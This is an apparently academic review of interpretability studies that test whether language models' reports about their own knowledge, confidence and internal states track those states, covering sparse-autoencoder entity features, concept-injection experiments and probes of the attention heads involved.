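Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features like these in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not the other.

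Some features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four kinds. In Gemma 2 2B, the best of these were in the middle layers. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were active more often on these.

To see what the features do, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown feature made it decline almost every time, and adding the known feature made it decline slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player the researchers had invented, the model normally declined, but with the known feature added it made up an answer. The added features were about twice the usual size of the activations, so the model may have been far from its normal condition.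 The researchers also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write the unknown feature, and it then declined much less often. This is better evidence that the feature has a role when nobody is steering the model, because it doesn't depend on adding such large activations.

The evidence doesn't clearly show whether the features indicate that a name is familiar or that the model knows facts about the entity. Famous people have familiar names and the model knows facts about them, while new songs have unfamiliar titles and the model couldn't have learned facts about them. Familiar names about which the model knows very little would be the most useful test, but the researchers excluded some of these when they discarded entities that were neither known nor unknown by their standard. One example points towards familiarity, because the unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan",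 a misspelling of a name about which the model knows a great deal. However, the model might not be able to recall those facts from the misspelled name.

The way the model uses the features supports reading them as *I know about this*. Adding the unknown feature made the attention heads that extract facts about a name attend less to that name, and adding the known feature made them attend more. If training shaped the features to control this retrieval, their function is to indicate whether there are facts to find. In that case, a known feature that is active on Karpathy when there are no facts to find misrepresents whether there are any. The features already existed in the base model, before the developer trained it to decline questions, so this function can't have come from that later training. The later training may have put them to an additional use in declining.

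Even on that reading, the feature is about what the model has stored and could recall, not about the answer state. That capacity exists in the weights whether or not anyone has asked a question. Ferrando and colleagues write in their paper that the features suggest models might have self-knowledge, but the abstract of the conference version of *Do I Know This Entity?* claims that the features show it.

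A researcher could distinguish the two contents by removing a model's facts about a famous player while leaving what it has learned about how common the name is. If the known feature stopped responding to the name, it would be tracking what the model can recall. If it stayed active, the simpler explanation would be that it tracks familiarity, though that would not be the only possible explanation.

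Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Adding the unknown feature to questions about known entities made "yes" less likely, and adding the known feature to questions about unknown entities made it slightly more likely. But without steering, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" for unknown entities, which normally activate the unknown feature. In those cases, the feature would be right whether it means *this name is unfamiliar* or *I don't know about this*, but the model's "yes" would be false.

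## What happened when researchers altered a model's states and asked it to report them?

It is unclear what a confidence rating is about, but a researcher can also ask a model directly about its own processing. If the model answers "I detect an injected thought about bread", that sentence is plainly about the model's own states, and it is false if nobody injected anything. But as with "I am 90% sure", we still have to ask separately whether the process that produced the sentence is about those states too.

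### Injecting a word into Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind on Claude models from Anthropic, where he works. To get the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the pattern on some trials while the model read the question and replied, and added nothing on sham trials.

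He tried 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed that there was an injected thought before using the word. The order matters because a model can read the word in its own output and infer the injected thought from it. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, said its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

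Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models claimed an injection in 100 sham trials, where nothing was injected, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. With so few false alarms, guessing is unlikely to explain the 20% success rate.

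Lindsey tested whether the pattern made the model more likely to say yes. He injected it while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yeses. He also tested whether the pattern made the model more likely to talk about bread, which it could do only by claiming an injection. He changed the prompt so that the model would name a concept whichever answer it gave, and it still detected 18% of the injections.

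### Accurate reports and possible errors

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
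- Internality: the influence runs inside the network and not through the model's output. A model that works out from its own last few sentences that it is obsessed with a topic fails this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal state that represents the state described, with a content such as *a thought about love*.

Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that "love" becomes the most likely next word, then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word comes out as "love". The sentence is true, grounded and internal, but the model had no internal representation of thinking about love before it produced the word. The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes this case. Lindsey equates metacognitive representation with what philosophers call a higher-order thought, so whether a report is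 about an internal state also depends on this criterion.

He doesn't claim to have shown that any of his models meet it, and his evidence is indirect. An urge to say "bread" can make a model say "bread", but it can't by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought. Some other process has to turn the urge into an answer about it. He adds that this process may represent very little of the original thought, perhaps only that it was unusual in the context.

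The accuracy criterion applies to individual reports, so it is compatible with the idea that the kind of state that produces them must be able to be wrong in order to be about something. A false report can't be an example of introspective awareness in Lindsey's sense, just as a false belief can't be knowledge, but the mechanism behind the accurate reports may sometimes produce false ones. A model could meet the fourth criterion without the first if, for instance, it had an internal state with the content *a thought about love* when the thought was about war, which would be a clear case of higher-order misrepresentation.

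Any case of higher-order misrepresentation would be among the failures. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply began "I don't detect an injected thought" and continued "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The denial is false. But Lindsey points out that the model might have registered the thought and denied it for another reason, such as a trained reluctance to discuss such things. It might also have registered nothing. The model misrepresented its activations only if it had an internal state that represented them as normal, and a denial is weak evidence of such a state.

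### Taking credit for an inserted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to producing an error about the model's own past. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually, and reasonably, said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for "bread" over the original sentence, before the inserted reply. This time the model often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

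Injecting a different word didn't have this effect. Nor did injecting "bread" only after the inserted reply, while the model read the question about what it had meant. So the answer depends on the state the model was in before the word appeared, which is what one would want from a signal about past intentions. What the answer gets wrong depends on how we read it:

| Content of the model's answer | After the injection |
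|---|---|
| *I produced the word "bread"* | false, because Lindsey inserted it |
| *I had "bread" in mind before the word appeared* | true, because the injection put it there |
| *"Bread" is a natural response to that sentence* | false, because the sentence has nothing to do with bread |

Lindsey favours a reading on which the model draws on a stored intention, and the injection creates a false one. On the last reading in the table, the model judges that the word fits the sentence, whose representation now has bread mixed into it, without drawing on any intention. That would be a first-order judgement, like the judgement of how well an answer fits a question that seems to lie behind Gemma's stated confidence. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the text. But a model could copy a sentence correctly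 while misjudging what the sentence brings to mind. He accepts that a model might draw on anything between the raw text and a fully formed intention.

Injections at a layer slightly over halfway through the network worked best for this effect. Injections at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts didn't produce it. Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms in different contexts, so evidence that one kind of self-report is about the model's states doesn't show that the others are.

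### Reports of an injection when only the prompt changed

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the descriptions *someone altered my activations* and *my current state is unusual* are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a condition they call gaslighting. In this condition they injected nothing, but put a passage before the question telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and must bring it up in every response. They used open models because they couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used.

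With only two answers available, injection or no injection, several models reported injections that hadn't happened. These are the figures for three of them:

| Model | Reported an injection when nothing was done | when a concept was injected | when only the prompt pushed a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

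Like Claude, Gemma made no errors on sham trials, but it was more than four times as likely to report an injection after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections more convincingly, but they also labelled prompt-only trials as injections.

Whether these answers misrepresent a state depends on what we take the signal behind them to represent. The table shows when a "yes" would be correct, assuming that the obsessive prompt does make the model's processing unusual.

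| Trial | *This text is strange* | *My processing is unusual* | *Someone altered my activations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, ordinary text | wrong | right | right |
| Obsessive prompt, no injection | right | right | wrong |
| Neither | wrong | wrong | wrong |

On the middle reading, the English sentence "a thought was injected" was false, but the signal made no mistake, because the model had no other way to report that something was odd. Similarly, a night guard whose only two buttons are "burglar" and "all clear" may press "burglar" when a window blows open without mistaking the wind for a person.

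Singh and colleagues then added a third button that let the model answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40.2% of real injections and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6% of them. The researchers count this as a failure to tell the two apart. The failure was only partial, since the model answered "injection" on just 17.3% of prompt-only trials and 11.7% of sham trials. If the three kinds of trial were equally common, an answer of "injection" would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. However, these figures come from the layer and strength at which the model did best, and the rates varied a lot from concept to concept. With a differently worded prompt, the same model was near chance.

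The two-button test also has a weakness that may make the models look worse than they are. The prompt says the model must mention the concept in every response, but the instructions ask it to name a concept only if it believes a thought was injected. The easiest way to comply with the prompt is therefore to claim an injection. If a model claimed one for this reason, its answer would not be evidence of whether it had detected anything unusual.

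Researchers also disagree about how much the result matters. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective if the change arose inside the network and the report depends on it internally without being a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a real monitor could represent its states without representing their causes. A woman can know that her heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or an exam is the cause. So a model that fails to separate injections from odd prompts may still have a state about its own processing, with less specific content than the word "injected" suggests. And a model that does separate them could have learned the signature of an injection without representing its states at all.

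An injection can also change a model's report by changing what the model takes the question to be about. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models factual questions together with false evidence, and measured from the activations how strongly the model held each of two rival answers, such as Paris and Rome. They then asked the model to predict this measure from examples. When they injected the pattern for the false answer, the prediction for that answer rose, which they took as a sign that the model monitors its beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes given only the raw embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the rest of the prompt. The probes were right 48% to 57% of the time and the models 42% to 54%, on a task with three possible answers. The models may therefore have been estimating something about the names, such as how common they are, and injecting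 "Rome" may only have changed which names they used.

### The report that never moved

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models' reports track alterations to their internal states and found no real evidence that they do. He used eight open models from seven laboratories, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered each model while it processed ordinary test questions, for example by rescaling the activations at a middle layer, and asked it whether its computation had changed. He paired each altered run with a sham run on the same question.

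The largest set of results contains 11,216 such pairs from two of the models. The reports had an AUROC, the pairwise measure used earlier for confidence, of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. With so many trials, even a trivial advantage can look statistically significant, so Ferrara instead calculated the largest advantage the data allow, which was 0.15 percentage points. The result held when he extended the search to three models, six layers, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features.

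The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 7B reported no change on essentially every run. Mistral 7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered runs, but also on 89.5% of sham runs. Some models did respond to random disturbances. Phi-4, for example, reported a change on 58.0% of runs with a random pattern added, compared with 29.5% of runs with the intended alteration. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disruption in general, and notes that it did not help distinguish the intended alteration from a sham.

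The alterations left a detectable trace in the models' activations. Ferrara trained probes on the activations of two models, and the probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers, up to the last ones before the answer, the probes made no errors on 48 test cases. He concludes that the information reaches the end of the network and that the failure occurs between that point and the report.

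Qwen may have an internal signal that registers the alteration but doesn't reach its answer. The data would look the same if its answer weren't connected to any such signal. A probe will almost certainly find traces of an alteration in activations that someone has just changed, and those traces needn't belong to a signal whose function is to indicate alterations. Qwen's "no" is false on every altered run, but an answer that stays the same whatever the researcher does to the network gives no sign of coming from a state about the network.

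Ferrara also trained the same Qwen model further on 400 random activation patterns, teaching it to report when one had replaced the activations of the first few tokens. On 100 new patterns it reported every replacement, and on 100 sham runs it reported none, giving an AUROC of about 1. The case for a signal about alterations is much stronger in this model than in the others, because training corrected its answers according to whether an alteration had taken place. If it now reported a change on a sham run, there would be good reason to call that an error about its own state. But the training also rewarded any cue that accompanied the replacements, such as strange activations at the start of the text, so the model may have learned to report the cue instead. We would need a case in which only one of the two was present to know which it learned to report.

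In the untrained Qwen model, only the confidence it reported changed when its states were altered. It answered "no change" on all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs with a usable reply, but when Ferrara asked how sure it was, its average confidence was 0.62 on the altered runs and 0.86 on the sham runs. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight estimates, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

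Qwen was less confident in its answer of "no change" on altered runs, where it was always false, than on sham runs, where it was true. If the content of the confidence signal is *my answer is correct*, the signal moved in the right direction, but it was still far too high on the altered runs, where the right confidence was zero. The drop may not mean that Qwen's confidence registered the alteration, because altering a network might lower its confidence in anything it said. One could check this by making the same alteration and asking it an easy sum. Ferrara mentions that Martorell and Bianchi have measured graded numerical self-reports while varying the strength of the intervention, and graded answers seem better than yes-or-no answers for finding partial errors.

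Ferrara's results are compatible with Lindsey's. Claude Opus 4.1 is far more capable than any model Ferrara tested, and Lindsey injected activation patterns for meaningful words, whereas most of Ferrara's alterations damaged or rescaled activations without adding a concept to name. Lindsey also found that random patterns were hard to notice. Opus 4.1 reported them on only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as his strongest injections.

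### The right event and the wrong concept

Models sometimes report correctly that something was injected but misidentify it. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detection doesn't depend on which concept was injected. They argue that models detect that something anomalous has occurred but can't reliably identify it, and often name common words instead. Ferrara cites a similar finding by Hahami and colleagues, whose models detected interventions far more reliably than they identified them.

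Suppose a researcher injects the concept "bread" into a model, and the model replies that it detects an injected thought about apples. This looks like the best example so far of higher-order misrepresentation, because the reply refers to a particular state but describes it falsely.

But the "yes" and the word that follows it may have different causes. Lindsey found that when one Claude variant reported an injected concept on trials without one, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". If a model answers "apple" after an injection of "bread" for the same reason, the word is a guess. The signal that prompted the "yes" might mean only *something here is out of place*, which includes no concept and so can't be wrong about one. It would point to the injected state without describing it. Near misses, such as "toast" or "flour" after "bread" and "sail" or "tide" after "ocean", would be better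 evidence of a description, because the model would be tracking the concept and getting it slightly wrong.

Opus 4.1 did better than that, because a trial counted towards Lindsey's 20% only if the model named the right concept, and common guesses would match 50 random words much less often. However, the injected pattern makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply, so once the model has answered "yes" and has to name something, the pattern may produce the word directly, as with "love". In that case, only detecting the injection would require a state about a state.

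Lindsey's trials with reversed patterns show the limits of this method. He subtracted the pattern for a word instead of adding it, and at a suitable strength the model detected the change about as often as before. It named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what concept, if any, the reverse of "bread" stands for, so we can't say whether "Pennsylvania" was a mistake.

### The same alteration and a different question

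If a report is about an alteration, it shouldn't change when the alteration stays the same and only the wording of the question changes, but models' reports often do. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B detected injections when they stated the task as an instruction but not when they presented it as a conversation. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining injections, it answered yes on 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection showed any sign of the injected concept.

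Zou and colleagues measured this more exactly. They gave a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked it to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no text of its own to go by. When the labels were the digits in order, Llama 3.1 8B named the right position on 72% of injected trials and answered "none" on 70% of clean trials, where nothing was injected. When the digits were shuffled, it named the right position on only 36% of injected trials and answered "none" on 13% of clean trials, wrongly reporting an alteration on the other 87%.

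Shuffling the labels makes the model look up the label for the position it has found, but doesn't change the hidden state it is reporting on. The report can therefore go wrong at the lookup while an internal signal about the position remains right. Errors on the clean trials are harder to explain this way, because answering "none" requires no lookup. Perhaps the unfamiliar layout lowered the threshold for reporting a change, much as Lau's criterion is supposed to affect whether people report seeing something.

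Later training can affect the threshold too. Lindsey compared released Claude models with variants that had the same first stage of training but then learned not to refuse requests. Some of the variants often claimed injections on sham trials, which the released models never did. Models with only the first stage of training claimed injections on sham trials at least as often as they correctly identified real ones. A false alarm in one of these variants may mean that a signal about the model's states misfired, or equally that the model has learned to go along with whatever the user proposes.

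### Inside the network

One way to find out whether a denial comes from a state that describes the activations as normal is to examine the features inside the network. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, Macar and colleagues found two groups of features involved in detecting injections. One group, which they call evidence carriers, responds to the disturbance. The other, the gate features, comes later in the network and produces the default answer, "no". The model reports an injection only after the evidence carriers suppress the gate features.

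This is the same arrangement as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off a default refusal to answer. It suggests that the model says "I don't detect anything" by default. When an injection is too weak to activate the evidence carriers, the denial is false, but the model needn't contain any state with the false content *my activations are normal*, so a missed injection is poor evidence of higher-order misrepresentation. An evidence carrier that became active on a sham trial would be better evidence, provided we could say what its content was.

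Zou and colleagues traced attention heads, which move information between tokens, in small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They also found two groups. About 32 heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position. The researchers call these gate heads, but unlike Macar's gate features, these heads promote a report. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position the model reports.

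In the first of three interventions, the researchers injected a concept and then set the gate heads' outputs to the values they would have had without it. The models answered "none" much more often, even when the researchers made sure that the router heads still carried the position of the injection. The network still held information about the altered state, but the report did not reflect it because the intervention had broken a known connection between them. When the gate heads are left alone, the models name the right position on 44% to 66% of trials, averaged over the different sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

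The researchers also made the models report the wrong position. They injected a concept at one position and forced the router heads to attend to another. The position they chose for the router heads became the most common answer in all three models, though less dependably in Gemma. In a third experiment, without injecting a concept, they copied in gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router-head run on about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate-head run on 3% to 5%.

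If the router heads' output means *the activations at position 6 were altered*, it was false in both of these experiments. This is the closest any of the studies comes to showing that one state misrepresents another. It fits Harding's account of incorrect representations, except that the misrepresented property belongs to the model's activations and not to the text, which was the same on every run.

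The rival reading is that the router heads' output means only *position 6 is the one to name*. Zou and colleagues compare these heads to retrieval heads, which other researchers have found pick out a needed passage from a long document. If the router heads do the same for ordinary questions about a list, they have no special connection with the model's own states, and their output is about whatever the question asks for. When the researchers put the concept word itself into the text instead of injecting its pattern, the models rarely named that position, so the heads weren't just looking for an odd word. When they injected random patterns of the same length as the concept patterns, accuracy fell below chance, which also rules out a simple detector of long vectors. Neither control shows what the router heads do when nobody is asking about injections, which is the evidence needed to decide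 between the readings.

The random patterns also limit what we can say the gate heads' signal is about. If it meant *something altered my activations*, it should respond to random alterations as well as meaningful ones. Zou and colleagues found that the gate heads depend less on the size of a change than on how well it aligns with the patterns the heads respond to. Between concepts that models located well and those they located badly, the size of the changes that the heads read differed by a factor of at most about 1.2, while the measures of alignment differed by factors of 1.1 to 3.9. The researchers had also kept only the concepts that were easiest to locate before they began. The signal of such a selective detector might be about some kinds of disturbance, but counting every disturbance it misses as an error would assume a very broad content for which there is little evidence.

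### Reports that training has corrected

A researcher can also alter a model by training it and then ask what has changed. Singh and colleagues regard a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose between options on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random preferences, such as how much weight to put on each of five features of a flat or a refrigerator. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. In a fresh conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

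The answers correlated with the weights that governed the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The weights were random, so models without this training could not guess them. The trained models could not infer them from their own choices, which were in other conversations. The researchers then trained the models further on examples of accurate reports. On kinds of choice that this training hadn't covered, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't implanted also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

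These reports have several of the features needed to claim that they are about an internal state. A model could say that it gives a lot of weight to price when its choices show that it gives little, and with a correlation of 0.54 it must often have made this kind of error. The weights exist whether or not anyone asks the model to report them. The second round of training corrected the reports by comparing them with the weights rather than with what a sensible buyer would want. If training gives a signal its function, a report that gets the weight wrong after that training is an error about the model.

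If the report is wrong, it is wrong about something more like a settled habit than a passing thought. The weights are a disposition to choose in certain ways, which persists when the model is doing something else. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of training may have stored a statement such as *I care about price* alongside the habit, and that the models may look it up when asked. The statement would still represent the model's own preferences and could still be false, but the model would have formed it during training, not by observing the choice as it happened. If someone later changed the habit but not the stored statement, the model would go on describing preferences it no longer had.
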